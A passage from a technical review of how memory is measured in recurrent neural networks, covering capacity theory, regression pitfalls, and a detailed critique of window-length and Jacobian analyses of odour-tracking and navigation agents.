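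The other error usually lowers the estimate. Multiplying repeatedly by W_h turns the vectors W_x, W_h W_x, W_h² W_x and so on towards the slowest-fading directions, until they are nearly parallel. Each older input then adds only a tiny component in a new direction. In simulations of random networks with 100 units, Ballarin and colleagues found that these components usually shrank faster than exponentially. The standard formula for M_k inverts the units' covariance matrix, but a computer working in double precision cannot distinguish variances below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ from zero. The matrix is ill-conditioned, so slight rounding errors cause large errors in its inverse, and the estimate misses part of the capacity. Ridge regression does not recover it, because the penalty alters these same small variances.

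The errors have affected advice on network design. A 2020 paper recommended sparse connections because they appeared to increase memory, but Ballarin and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the numerical properties of sparse random matrices. Rings and similar designs score well in simulation because their vectors stay far from parallel.

Their remedy avoids the inversion. They put the vectors W_x, W_h W_x, W_h² W_x and so on side by side in a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to separate its directions from their sizes. They then compute the memory curve from the directions alone, because the sizes cause the trouble. Some error remains, so they average the curve over many random choices of W_x (1,000 in their tests), which is valid because W_x does not affect the true curve. The averaged curves agreed with the theorem. But the method needs known weights and linear units,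 so it cannot correct a regression on recordings from a brain or a trained tanh network.

Both errors can arise in any regression on 64 or more correlated units. For a variable unrelated to the hidden state, a regression on 64 units gives an R² of about 0.06 with 1,000 independent samples and about 0.32 with 200. Because successive steps are so alike, even a long recording may contain few effective samples. Scoring on held-out episodes removes this upward bias, but the regression remains ill-conditioned. Part of the measured memory may lie in directions where activity varies so little that their contribution to the fit depends on the ridge penalty or rounding. Different penalties could therefore give different best windows for the same recording.

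The faintest directions may matter little to the agent, since the layers that compute its action would need very large weights to read them. A ridge fit that leaves them out may therefore be a better guide than an exact fit to what the agent can use.

### Saturation and correlated units

The memory capacity of a network with tanh units can fall below the bound of N. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, prove that changing only the size of the inputs can move a random nonlinear network's capacity from the maximum of N to the minimum of 1. Their inputs are +σ or −σ at random, and their units approximate tanh with a response that is linear for small signals and saturates completely for large ones. When σ is small enough, the network is effectively linear and its capacity is N. When σ is large enough, every input drives all units to their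 limits, so the hidden state shows only the sign of the latest input. In simulations, the capacity of every design they tried eventually dropped to 1 as the inputs grew.

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity "has no practical value". This is a fair conclusion when capacity is used to rank architectures. It applies less to a memory curve measured on the inputs an agent actually encounters, as long as the experimenter treats the curve as a joint property of agent and environment. The same agent could, for example, have a shorter curve in a plume with stronger odour.

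Adding units to the readout also has diminishing returns for memory capacity. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, found this in a simulation of 1,000 tanh units that all received the same random signal, each with its own noise. Earlier theories ignored correlations between units and predicted that capacity would grow in proportion to the number of units read out. Takasu and Aoyagi derived the slowdown mathematically and showed that even very weak correlations, of order 1/√N, are enough to cause it.

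Noise reduces what each unit retains about the input, but it also makes the units less alike, so capacity growth slows less when the noise is stronger. A strong shared signal makes the units more alike, so growth slows faster. In 100 networks with randomly chosen settings, capacity growth per unit halved sooner where the units were more strongly correlated.

When the network is noise-free and not chaotic, the capacity missing from the linear fit is nonlinear. The hidden state holds products and powers of past inputs, and the linear and nonlinear capacities add up to the number of units read out. With noise or chaos, the total is lower. A weak linear fit to a trained network may therefore mean that the network has lost the past inputs, or that it has kept combinations of them that a linear probe cannot separate.

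### What a memory needs to hold in a partially observed task

Capacity theory assumes random input, but the observations in a task have structure that a memory can exploit. Eberhard and colleagues study memory traces, which are exponential averages with a separate component for each possible observation. In the T-maze, the cue's component fades as the agent walks down the corridor, but no other observation adds to it, so even a small remaining value identifies the cue.

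The decay for a corridor of k steps is (k − 1)/k, which corresponds to a span of 2k − 1. The fit curve of an agent built this way for an 8-step corridor would peak at a span of 15, although the agent has to remember one observation for only about eight steps.

Their theorems compare traces with windows of the last m observations by the size of the set of candidate functions the agent has to learn from. For decays below 1/2, which means spans below 3, the two are equivalent as far as the bounds show. For longer spans, traces can be far more efficient. In the T-maze, this measure of complexity grows exponentially with corridor length for windows but only polynomially for traces. In long corridors, trained agents also succeeded more often with traces than with a stack of the last k observations.

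Long averages also help when individual observations are unreliable and the state of the world rarely changes. Zhao and colleagues relate this to the belief vector. Let b_t be the logarithm of the belief, up to a constant that does not affect the probabilities. The optimal update is

b_t = log(T exp(b_{t−1})) + log-likelihoods of the new observation

where T contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. This is nonlinear in general. But if the states follow one another in a fixed cycle, T merely reorders the entries of b_{t−1}, and the update becomes linear. A linear recurrent network can then carry the log-belief exactly, provided a nonlinear layer first converts each observation into log-likelihoods.

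For a world that departs from its fixed pattern with a small probability of order ε, they propose the filter

w_t = (1 − δ) P w_{t−1} + δ · log-likelihoods of the new observation

where P is the reordering. This is an exponential average of the evidence, except that P moves the stored evidence along with the expected state at every step. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with δ proportional to 1/log(1/ε) and a small enough constant, the filter's error in identifying the state shrinks at the rate ε log(1/ε). The optimal nonlinear filter has the same rate.

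In their two-state example, the state switches at each step with probability 1 − ε, and each observation is correct 90% of the time. With δ = 0.7/log(1/ε), the span is about 12 at ε = 0.01, although the state fails to switch only once in 100 steps on average. The memory can be much shorter than that interval because a few observations are enough to identify the state.

This example also shows how the window-length procedure can mislead. The filter reverses the sign of its stored evidence at every step to follow the switching state. An ordinary average does not, so successive observations largely cancel in it. For ε = 0.01, the calculated R² falls from 0.66 at a span of 1 to 0.13 at a span of 12. An experimenter who saw the curve fall from the start might conclude that the network does no averaging, although its memory is close to optimal. The same could happen with an agent that adjusts its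 stored evidence for its own movement. The version of the filter for worlds with actions does this, using a P that depends on the agent's last action.

The theorems show that good linear memories exist, but they don't guarantee that training finds them. Zhao and colleagues tested whether training does find them, using a game with twelve positions on a ring. The agent sees only which of four beacons currently has the strongest signal, and it sometimes slips or overshoots. Agents with the filter built in used twelve numbers of memory and quickly learned to score well. Agents that had to learn a standard linear memory from scratch did worse, even with 256 numbers.

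## Odour-tracking agents: the window-length analysis in full

Singh and colleagues applied the window-length procedure to networks that are harder to interpret than those in the last two sections, because training has shaped their weights, their units are nonlinear, and the agents' own movements determine what they smell. For each agent, the fit peaks at a window of about 9 steps for average odour concentration and about 47 steps for average odour encounters. The study also has three other kinds of evidence about memory to compare with these peaks.

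### The plume and the agents

The simulated odour source sits in a flat arena of 12 by 10 metres and releases puffs at random, at an average rate of 100 per second. A wind of 0.5 metres per second carries them, and small random pushes spread them sideways. A puff starts with a radius of 1 cm and grows by 1 cm per second, and its concentration falls with the cube of its radius. Eight metres downwind, a single puff has about one five-thousandth of its starting concentration.

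The wind keeps one direction in the "constant" configuration, turns once by 45° in "switch-once", and turns about every three seconds in "switch-many". A fourth configuration, "sparse", has steady wind but only 40% as many puffs.

At each step, the agent receives the two components of the wind relative to its body and the odour concentration at its location. These three numbers feed a recurrent layer of 64 tanh units, and further layers convert the hidden state into a turn and a forward movement. The maximum speeds roughly match those of a fruit fly. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, or 12 seconds at 25 steps per second.

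The preprint *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) describes the training in more detail. An agent earned 100 points for coming within 20 cm of the source and small amounts for getting closer. It lost a little at every step and 10 points for straying more than 2 metres from the plume. The recurrent agents trained for 1 million steps in steady wind and then for 4 million in switching wind.

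Singh and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random starting weights, tested each on 240 starting conditions per wind configuration, and analysed the five that succeeded most often. The results therefore describe networks that learned the task well. The study does not compare their memory with that of the other nine, a comparison that might have shown whether particular window lengths are associated with success.

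### What the agents do after losing the odour

The agents' behaviour depends on how long ago they last smelled the plume. While whiffs arrive less than half a second apart, an agent moves quickly upwind, often weaving in and out of the plume's edge ("tracking"). After about half a second without odour, it makes large, irregular movements, mostly across the wind ("recovering"). After a longer gap, it spirals or weaves in a regular pattern ("lost"). Singh and colleagues set the start of this last phase by eye for each agent, between 25 and 38 steps after its last contact with the plume.

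This sequence already requires memory. An agent that has smelled nothing for 15 steps and one that has smelled nothing for 35 can receive the same current input, yet they behave differently. The hidden state must therefore distinguish the two cases more than a second after the last whiff.

In switching wind, the agents also tend to fly along the local centreline of the plume rather than directly into the current wind. After the wind switches by 45°, they typically fly parallel to the plume, at about 45° to the wind.

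### Four history variables and two peaks

Singh and colleagues looked for four quantities in the hidden state that the agents do not receive as input:

- head direction, the agent's orientation relative to the ground
- time since the last odour encounter
- an exponential average of odour concentration
- an exponential average of odour encounters, where an encounter counts as 1 on the first step of a whiff and 0 on every other step, including the rest of the whiff

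The researchers plotted the hidden states along their first few principal components, the directions in which activity varies most, and coloured the points by each quantity in turn. The first author describes this as "visual evidence" in his thesis, *Machine Learning methods to enable Naturalistic Neuroscience and Neuroengineering* (Singh, 2021). The study reports no R² for head direction or time since the last encounter. Head direction is also a weak test of memory in steady wind, because the current wind reading reveals much of the agent's heading.

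For the two averages, the window-length procedure gave these best fits:

| Agent | Concentration: best window (steps) | R² | Encounters: best window (steps) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.86 | 44 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 46 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.91 | 44 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 8.8 | 0.90 | 47.2 | 0.59 |

The averages in the paper's text match this table for encounters but not for concentration, where the text has 7 steps and an R² of 0.91. No agent has a best window of 7. The preprint has the same mismatch, and neither version explains it. The mismatch makes little practical difference, since 7 steps last 0.28 seconds and 8.8 steps last 0.35, but the per-agent figures are safer to use.

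All ten windows are even numbers, which suggests that the search covered only every second length. The differences between agents are small compared with the expected width of such peaks, so the data hardly distinguish agents 1, 2 and 3 by their concentration windows.

After 30 steps without odour, the concentration average, as an exponential average with a span of 8, would have fallen to about 0.05% of its starting value, so it could hardly time the agents' change to the lost phase. The encounter average, with a span of 46, would still be at about 27% and could time that change.

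### Which way the regression ran

As Singh and colleagues describe it, the regression was an encoding fit, but their own results make that hard to accept.

An encoding fit with one history variable predicts activity along a single direction in the 64-dimensional space of hidden states. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, so the fit cannot explain a larger share of the total variance than that component does. In these agents, it took five to eight components to reach 90% of the variance, so the first must account for less than 90%. Yet three of the agents have an R² of 0.91 or 0.92 for average concentration. According to the preprint, both analyses used the same episodes, so a difference in data does not explain the conflict.

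An encoding fit could avoid this limit by averaging R² equally over the units instead of weighting them by variance. This would require most of the 64 units to follow the odour average closely while a few high-variance units supplied nearly all the other activity, which is possible but unlikely.

The lost phase is another reason to doubt an encoding fit. During this phase, the hidden state in four of the five agents moves round a loop with a period of 17 to 28 steps, while the odour average stays close to zero and so cannot explain the variation. The data contain a lot of this variation because Singh and colleagues balanced the episodes so that half were failures.

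A decoding fit would explain the figures, because the 64 units together could predict the average with an R² of 0.91 even if most of their activity were related to other things. An R² for the best single unit would also be compatible with the principal components. The preprint and the thesis use much the same wording as the paper, and none of the three gives an equation for the regression, so the published descriptions do not settle its direction. The regression call in the group's public code would show it, and that code is in the plumetracknets repository on the BruntonUWBio GitHub account.

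If the fit was a decoding fit, its peaks are weaker evidence about the network's own timescales. As in the two-unit example, a regression can combine fast and slow units into averages of intermediate length that no unit keeps. The best window would then be the one whose average is easiest to construct from the hidden state, and a network could have a peak at 8 steps without any unit having that timescale. Singh and colleagues also don't mention holding out episodes for the regression, although they did so for another analysis. Held-out episodes matter most for the slow encounter average, which takes few independent values in each episode.

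### What "window" means

Neither the paper nor the preprint says which pandas parameter its window lengths refer to. Besides the span, pandas accepts the centre of mass (the average age of the inputs) or the half-life (the time in which an input's weight halves). The same number means a different memory in each case, as these time constants for agent 3's two windows show:

| If the window is a | Concentration, 8 steps | Encounters, 46 steps |
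|---|---|---|
| Span | 4.0 steps (0.16 s) | 23.0 steps (0.92 s) |
| Centre of mass | 8.5 steps (0.34 s) | 46.5 steps (1.86 s) |
| Half-life | 11.5 steps (0.46 s) | 66.4 steps (2.65 s) |

Span is the most natural reading because it is comparable with a plain window length. Under this reading, the time constants are about half the published windows. The choice of reading does not affect the ratio between the two peaks, but it affects any comparison with timescales from the network's weights.

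### How one memory could produce both peaks

A single short memory can produce a gap like the one between the peaks because of how the encounter signal is defined. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has a fast memory for concentration and a slow one for encounters.

Suppose a unit keeps an exponential average of whether odour is present, with a span of 8. During a long whiff, its activity stays high. The encounter signal is 1 only on the first step of the whiff, so a short average of that signal fades while the odour is still there. A longer average spreads the initial pulse over the rest of the whiff and matches the unit better.

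The size of the effect depends on how long the whiffs last. Suppose that whiffs last 10 steps on average and gaps 40, with a constant chance of ending at each step. The covariance method used earlier then gives these peaks:

| Unit | Best span for odour presence | R² | Best span for encounters | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an average with a span of 8 | 8 | 1.00 | about 39 | 0.32 |
| Responds only to the current odour | 1 | 1.00 | about 19 | 0.42 |

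The first unit has a single memory with a span of 8, yet its peaks are about as far apart as those of the real agents. The second has no memory, but its encounter curve still peaks at 19 steps. Halving the length of whiffs and gaps moves the first unit's encounter peak to about 25.

The real agents have a higher R² for encounters, between 0.51 and 0.71, so their hidden states probably contain more information about past encounters than this one unit does. Their behaviour in the lost phase also shows that some memory lasts beyond a second. But the 47-step window alone is not good evidence of a 47-step memory. An experimenter could check by feeding the agents' recorded odour to simulated units with short memories and fitting encounter averages to them. If R² also peaked near 47 steps for those units, the window would mostly reflect the timing of the whiffs.

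The definition also helps to explain why the encounter fits are worse. Detecting the first step of a whiff is a nonlinear operation, so a network could retain recent concentrations very well and a linear regression on its hidden state could still predict the encounter count poorly. Concentration, in contrast, is one of the network's inputs. It is also much higher near the source, so if the regression used raw concentrations, a small part of each successful episode may have supplied much of the variance and strongly influenced the R² of about 0.9.

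Short episodes also complicate the longer window. An agent that starts 4 metres from the source and flies straight to it arrives in roughly 40 to 50 steps. If whiffs arrive at a constant rate, an average with a span of 46 that starts from zero reaches only about two thirds of its final level after 25 steps, and 89% after 50. Unless pandas rescales the early values, the average therefore partly reflects how long the episode has lasted, and a fit to it can pick up elapsed time as well as memory of encounters.

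### Predicting the agents' actions

To find out whether the four quantities matter for behaviour, Singh and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the agents' actions in successful episodes. They divided turns into left, centre and right and forward movement into fast and slow, which gives six possible actions. One version of the classifier received only the current wind and odour. The other also received the four history-dependent quantities. Both were scored on episodes that they had not seen in training:

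| Agent | Current input and four quantities | Current input only | Always the commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The four quantities add 10 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. Current input predicts much of what the agents do, but history clearly helps. The accuracies do not show how much of the gain comes from the two odour averages, because the classifier received all four quantities together.

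Singh and colleagues used permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled. Time since the last encounter was among the top two features in every agent, and was about as important as one component of the wind. Average odour concentration and average odour encounters were both far more important than current odour. Average concentration ranked above average encounters in four of the five agents, and head direction ranked between the two averages in four of them.

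This ranking agrees with the regression, in which concentration also had the better fit, but it is only rough evidence about the averages. Average concentration includes the current concentration, and the encounter average depends partly on the time since the last encounter. When two features overlap, the classifier can still use one after the other is shuffled, so both may appear less important than they are. Singh and colleagues call the estimates approximate because of these correlations and the coarse division of actions.

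The classifier also took its windows from the regression, so it shows that an 8-step average helps predict agent 3's actions, but not that it does so better than a 4-step or 20-step average. Repeating the classification for many windows would have produced a second curve, based on behaviour instead of neural activity. Even that curve would only show a correlation, because the classifier uses features of the odour record and never the hidden state.

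### Timescales from the recurrence Jacobian

The regression depends on a history variable that the experimenter chooses. Singh and colleagues also estimated memory directly from the network's update rule, using the recurrence Jacobian. This is a 64-by-64 matrix that describes how a tiny change in each unit at one step alters every unit at the next:

J_ij = ∂h_i(t) / ∂h_j(t−1) = (1 − h_i(t)²) · W_h,ij

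The factor 1 − h_i(t)² is the slope of tanh. It is close to 1 when a unit's activity is near zero and close to 0 when the unit is saturated, so the Jacobian changes from step to step.

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of activity that the update multiplies by a factor λ, its eigenvalue (if λ is complex, the pattern also rotates). If |λ| is 0.9, a small disturbance in that pattern shrinks by 10% at each step, which gives a time constant of −1/ln|λ|, or about 9.5 steps.

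Singh and colleagues chose one successful and one failed episode at random from each of three wind configurations. They computed the Jacobian at every step, with the input set to zero, and averaged the resulting time constants over time. Most were below about 12 steps, or half a second. This table compares the five slowest with the time constants of the regression windows, treating those windows as spans:

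| Agent | Five longest Jacobian timescales (steps) | Concentration window | Encounter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.5, 81.5, 16.9, 13.5, 8.3 | 4.0 | 31 |
| 2 | 95.7, 61.7, 16.6, 12.0, 9.6 | 5.0 | 22 |
| 3 | 56.5, 13.0, 7.7, 6.8, 5.8 | 4.0 | 23 |
| 4 | 86.4, 51.8, 15.1, 12.4, 9.7 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 86.2, 27.4, 8.6, 6.6, 5.6 | 6.0 | 22 |

The concentration peak fits this picture, since its time constants of 3 to 6 steps are within the range that contains most of the network's timescales. The encounter peak's time constant, however, falls in the gap between the one or two slowest patterns and all the others in every agent. The nearest pattern's time constant differs from it by about 5 steps in agents 2, 4 and 5, and by 10 to 14 steps in agents 1 and 3. A decoding fit can still build an intermediate average from faster and slower patterns, so the encounter window need not correspond to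 any single rate of forgetting in the network.

If the published windows are half-lives, the encounter time constants are 58 to 89 steps, and in agents 1 to 4 each is within 18% of one of the two slowest Jacobian timescales. This may be a coincidence, since there are two slow patterns to choose from and three possible meanings of "window". Even so, the interpretation depends on the unreported parameter.

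The two measures are not clearly correlated across agents either. Agent 1 has both the longest encounter window and the slowest pattern. But agent 3 has the second-longest encounter window, and its slowest pattern is faster than that of any other agent. With only five agents and such broad peaks, the analysis could easily miss a real relationship.

The long Jacobian timescales also call for caution because the published maxima, 56 to 117 steps, may overstate how long information survives. A time constant grows very quickly as λ approaches 1, so averaging it over time gives great weight to the moments of slowest forgetting. Suppose a pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.9 on half the steps and 0.99 on the other half. Its time constants are 9.5 and 99.5 steps, which average 54.5, but a disturbance subject to both rates in turn fades with a time constant of about 17 steps. The patterns also change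 from step to step, so a disturbance need not stay in the slowest one.

The method gives no timescale for patterns that grow, because its formula applies only to patterns that shrink. After training, W_h has several eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1, and in every agent at least one of them is real. Small disturbances in the corresponding directions grow until tanh limits them, which could be a way to hold information.

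The Jacobian also does not show what the network remembers. A slow pattern may carry odour, wind or head direction, and the analysis does not measure how strongly each input drives it. The regression, by contrast, tests for one named quantity but can miss memory of anything else.

The preprint contains further evidence that the rate of forgetting varies. In four of five agents, the hidden state took significantly longer to approach its typical lost-phase activity after the agent left the plume than to approach its typical tracking activity after the agent returned. An exponential average of an on-off signal rises and falls at the same rate, so one fixed span would not by itself produce this difference. Singh and colleagues compare this difference with an experiment in which flies took about twice as long to start searching across the wind after losing an odour as to surge upwind after finding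 one.

### Feedforward agents with a fixed history

The most direct test of how much history the task needs used agents with no hidden state. Singh and colleagues trained feedforward networks on the current observation and those from the previous 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps. As with the recurrent agents, they trained 14 networks of each type and kept the best five.

Agents with longer histories reached the source significantly more often when the wind changed direction, but history length had no significant effect in steady wind. The recurrent agents generally did better than all the feedforward ones, and their advantage was largest when the wind changed direction.

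These results support the short concentration window to some extent. Agents with 12 steps of history had an advantage in switching wind, which they should not have had if the task needed only the current observation and one or two earlier ones. The history contained wind readings as well as odour, and the advantage appeared when the wind changed, so memory of the wind may explain much of the advantage. Singh and colleagues also fitted straight lines to performance against history length, which show an overall trend but not the length at which more history stops helping.

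The experiment cannot test the 47-step encounter window, because 12 steps cover only about a quarter of it. The recurrent agents' advantage is consistent with a useful memory beyond 12 steps, but training could also explain part of it. They trained for 5 million steps, starting in steady wind, whereas the feedforward agents trained for 2 million, all in switching wind. According to the preprint, both durations were long enough for training to converge reliably, and the two-stage schedule did not help the feedforward agents. A feedforward agent with 50 steps of history would have been a more direct comparison. In *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, Rando, James and colleagues also built odour agents with a set memory length and found an optimal length.

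In the preprint, Singh and colleagues also tried agents with gated recurrent units, which resemble the LSTM. These agents did not perform significantly better than the simple recurrent ones, so difficulty holding information for longer was probably not what limited the simple networks in this task.

### How Singh and colleagues interpret the results

Singh and colleagues link the short concentration window to steering. A flying insect has to decide on turns within a fraction of a second, so they consider it plausible that the average over about 0.3 seconds is better encoded and more predictive. They relate the slower encounter average to findings in walking flies, and time since the last encounter to an internal clock proposed for moths.

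They conclude from the Jacobian and the feedforward agents that memories shorter than about half a second, together with reflexes, may be enough to track a plume in steady wind, and that longer memory becomes crucial when the wind changes direction. The feedforward results support this contrast between steady and switching wind quite well. The evidence for a specific memory of about two seconds is weaker because it comes mainly from the encounter fit.

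The paper acknowledges that other variables may explain the agents' decisions better than the four it examined. In the thesis, Singh adds that such variables could be highly correlated with the ones he studied. He also writes that he knows of no theoretical tool that could recover the actual computation of a recurrent network. A common approach is to look for fixed points, hidden states that the update leaves unchanged, but the trained agents had none.

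Singh and colleagues also describe their plume as an approximation. Real plumes contain thin filaments of odour, and the length and frequency of whiffs change with distance from the source in ways the simulator does not reproduce. This limitation affects the window lengths because the timing of whiffs influences the width of a fit curve and, for encounters, the position of its peak. With the same weights, the agents might have different best windows in a more realistic plume.

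## What linear probes find in other agents with memory

Singh and colleagues summarised an agent's past with running averages. Most other researchers who probe trained agents look for something more specific, such as where the agent was 30 steps ago, which object it saw at the start, or what an ideal observer would believe about the world. They mostly use decoding fits, and some also probe an untrained network to see how much of the score comes from training.

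### Recovering the past at fixed lags

Conrad and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the 64-unit LSTM that steers their simulated drone. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second in a 20-metre square, which it shares with ten other aircraft. At each step of 0.1 seconds it receives its distances to the edges of the square and noisy, intermittent readings of up to three nearby aircraft. Each target has its own probe. The scores on unseen episodes, where 1 is perfect, were:

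| Target | Score |
|---|---|
| Next action | 0.91 |
| Own position now | 0.80–0.86 |
| Range to nearest aircraft now | 0.72 |
| Own position and nearest range, 10 steps earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
| Own position and nearest range, 30 steps earlier | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest range, 10 steps ahead | 0.70 |
| Nearest range, 30 steps ahead | 0.69 |

Conrad and colleagues interpret the lower scores for earlier steps as a fading memory trace. But part of each score requires no memory, because a drone cannot get far in 30 steps. If its positions were spread evenly over the square, guessing that its earlier position was the same as its current one would score about 0.97 for 10 steps back and 0.70 for 30. Real flight paths probably cover the square less evenly, which would lower both figures. The current observation reveals the drone's position, so the natural baseline is a probe fitted to that observation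 alone, but Conrad and colleagues do not report one.

The scores for future steps raise the same doubt. The probe predicts the range 30 steps ahead better than it recovers anything from 30 steps back, even though the network cannot remember a range that the drone has not yet measured. The probe can do this because ranges change gradually and the network steers the drone. A high score at a lag of 30 steps is therefore compatible with a much shorter memory.

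*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed lags to estimate how far back an agent remembers and how far ahead it plans. The agent has a recurrent layer of 512 units and forages in a large grid world, seeing only a small part of it. For each lag, a ridge regression predicts the displacement between the agent's current position and its position that many steps earlier or later. The paper compares the error with that of a baseline that uses average displacement. This baseline is stricter than random guessing, but it does not show how well the current observation alone would predict the displacement.

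They fitted each regression on the first 75% of an episode and scored it on the rest, so the agent was in the same arena for both. Some of their agents were also trained to report their own position through an output layer attached to the hidden state. A good fit is less surprising in those agents because training directly rewards a decodable position. Removing this objective reduced performance in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that keeping track of position helps most when the agent has far to travel.

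### Lost information and re-encoded information

Conrad and colleagues also used their probes to measure damage to the drone's memory. They ran pairs of simulations with the same starting conditions and random seed. The drone flew normally in one simulation of each pair, while in the other an outside controller took over for 10 or 20 steps and then returned control. The LSTM kept updating during the takeover, but on observations produced by the outside controller's steering.

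A probe fitted to normal flights may do badly on the hidden state after a takeover even if the network has lost no information, because the network may now store the same information in a form that doesn't fit the probe's weights. Suppose the probe scores 0.80 on normal flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones, while a new probe fitted to interrupted flights scores 0.75. Of the 0.30 drop, 0.25 comes from the change of form, and 0.05 reflects information that a linear probe can no longer recover.

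Conrad and colleagues call the difference between the two separately fitted probes the "within-arm gap", which is 0.05 in this example. They also calculate a "corrected gap" by keeping the original probe and subtracting an estimate of the error caused by the change of form.

From 15 to 60 steps after the handback, the corrected gaps were largest for past quantities and the network's next action, and generally smaller for current quantities. This pattern is expected if the network can use new observations to re-estimate the present but not the past. It is better evidence of memory than the raw scores, although a path steered by another controller may also be harder to infer from the drone's current position.

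Larger corrected gaps were associated with more lost successes, episodes in which the interrupted drone failed but its uninterrupted twin succeeded. The lost-success rate was 39% in the quarter of episodes with the smallest gaps and 54% in the quarter with the largest. The association remained after Conrad and colleagues controlled for the drone's displacement, heading error and distance from the nearest aircraft at handback.

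To test the memory's effect directly, they copied the LSTM's hidden and cell states from the interrupted flight into the matching normal flight at the moment of handback, leaving the drone's physical state and current observation unchanged. The collision rate after handback rose by 4.6%. Since only the memory differed, it must affect how the network steers.

The transplant replaces the whole memory, so it does not show which of the probed quantities matters. The inserted memory also comes from a flight along a different path, so its mismatch with the drone's surroundings may cause collisions even if the memory has lost no information. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that lower decodability does not necessarily mean the information is gone, and suggest adding nonlinear probes.

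### Beliefs in networks trained to predict reward

In a small task, an experimenter can calculate the ideal Bayesian belief and probe for it directly. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) does this with networks of 50 gated recurrent units that learned to predict reward. The networks take no actions. They receive an odour and then, 6 to 14 steps later, a reward, on the same schedule as mice in an earlier experiment. The reward always comes in one task but is missing on 10% of trials in the other, so the longer the wait there, the more likely it is that no reward is coming. The ideal belief consists of 25 probabilities covering the phase of the trial and the time elapsed in it.

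A linear regression from the 50 units to these probabilities had a held-out R² of 0.61 in the task with certain rewards and 0.67 in the task with omissions. Before training, the same networks scored 0.38 and 0.41. Training therefore made the hidden states more like beliefs, although the networks learned only from errors in one number, the predicted reward. But the untrained networks already reached about three fifths of the final score.

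Hennig and colleagues added random noise to every unit before fitting to prevent overfitting. The noise had a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own. It also stops the regression from relying on directions in which activity hardly varies, which caused the numerical trouble in simulations of random networks.

A linear readout could recover the beliefs even from an untrained network with suitably scaled random weights. Once its reward readout had been fitted, this network could also predict reward nearly as well as the trained ones. The task did not require a decodable belief, since trained networks with only two units predicted reward accurately even though their hidden states matched the beliefs less well.

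Trained and random networks differed in how long their activity took to return to the fixed point where it settles without input. Hennig and colleagues started each network at this point, gave it one odour, and counted the steps until the squared distance from the point fell below 0.001. They call this count the odour memory, and they measured a reward memory in the same way.

After an odour, the ideal belief returns to its resting state soon after the latest possible reward time, which is 14 steps after the odour. After a reward, it takes only about 10 steps. Every trained network also had a longer odour memory than reward memory. The networks trained with guaranteed rewards all had longer odour memories than those trained with omissions, and they never had to stop expecting a reward that didn't come. In the best random networks, both memories lasted around 200 steps.

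This measure requires no history variable, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess the right one, but it does not show what the lingering activity represents. Its results also can't be compared directly with spans or time constants. If the squared distance starts at 1 and the activity fades exponentially, the squared distance takes about 3.5 time constants to reach 0.001, so a memory of 14 steps by this measure corresponds to a time constant of about 4 steps.

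A linear fit can also miss a belief that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, therefore estimated mutual information, which measures how many bits of information the hidden state contains about the belief, whether or not the encoding is linear. They trained five kinds of recurrent network on T-mazes and on a mountain hike in which the agent senses only a noisy altitude, and used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information at intervals during training.

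In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor, mutual information and reward had a correlation of 0.82 across networks and stages of training, and no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information achieved the maximum reward. In the four other settings, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

The 5-bit threshold is a poor test of whether a network remembers the cue. The maze has 102 possible states, from 51 positions and two treasure locations. If all are equally likely, the position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure's location for 1. A network could therefore exceed 5 bits by counting its steps, even if it retained no information about which way to turn.

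Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that wander at random and have no effect on reward. During training, the hidden states came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones, and this continued after the agent's performance had peaked. With four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to what matters for the agent's actions, and how that number changes over training is a better one.

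### What blind navigation agents remember

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simulated houses without sight. Each agent receives its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the goal's location. It can detect a wall only by trying to move and failing. Its three-layer LSTM carries 3,072 numbers from step to step. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes in houses not used in training.

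Wijmans and colleagues decoded three kinds of information from this memory:

| Target | Decoder | Trained agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the last action caused a collision | Linear | 98% correct | 50%, random guessing |
| Map of free space near the agent's path | Nonlinear | 32.5% overlap with the true map | 12.5%, untrained network |
| Own position 100 steps earlier | Nonlinear | Error of 1.0 m | Error of 3.2 m, memory from a different run |

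Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers are enough for 96% accuracy on collisions, so the collision signal is concentrated in a small part of the memory. The map result has the most informative baseline, because an untrained LSTM led along the same path received the same observations. The same comparison did not show a map in agents with a depth camera, where the overlap was 42.9% for the untrained memory and 40.1% for the trained one. The trained memory scored better on a different accuracy measure, so Wijmans and colleagues treat the result for sighted agents as inconclusive.

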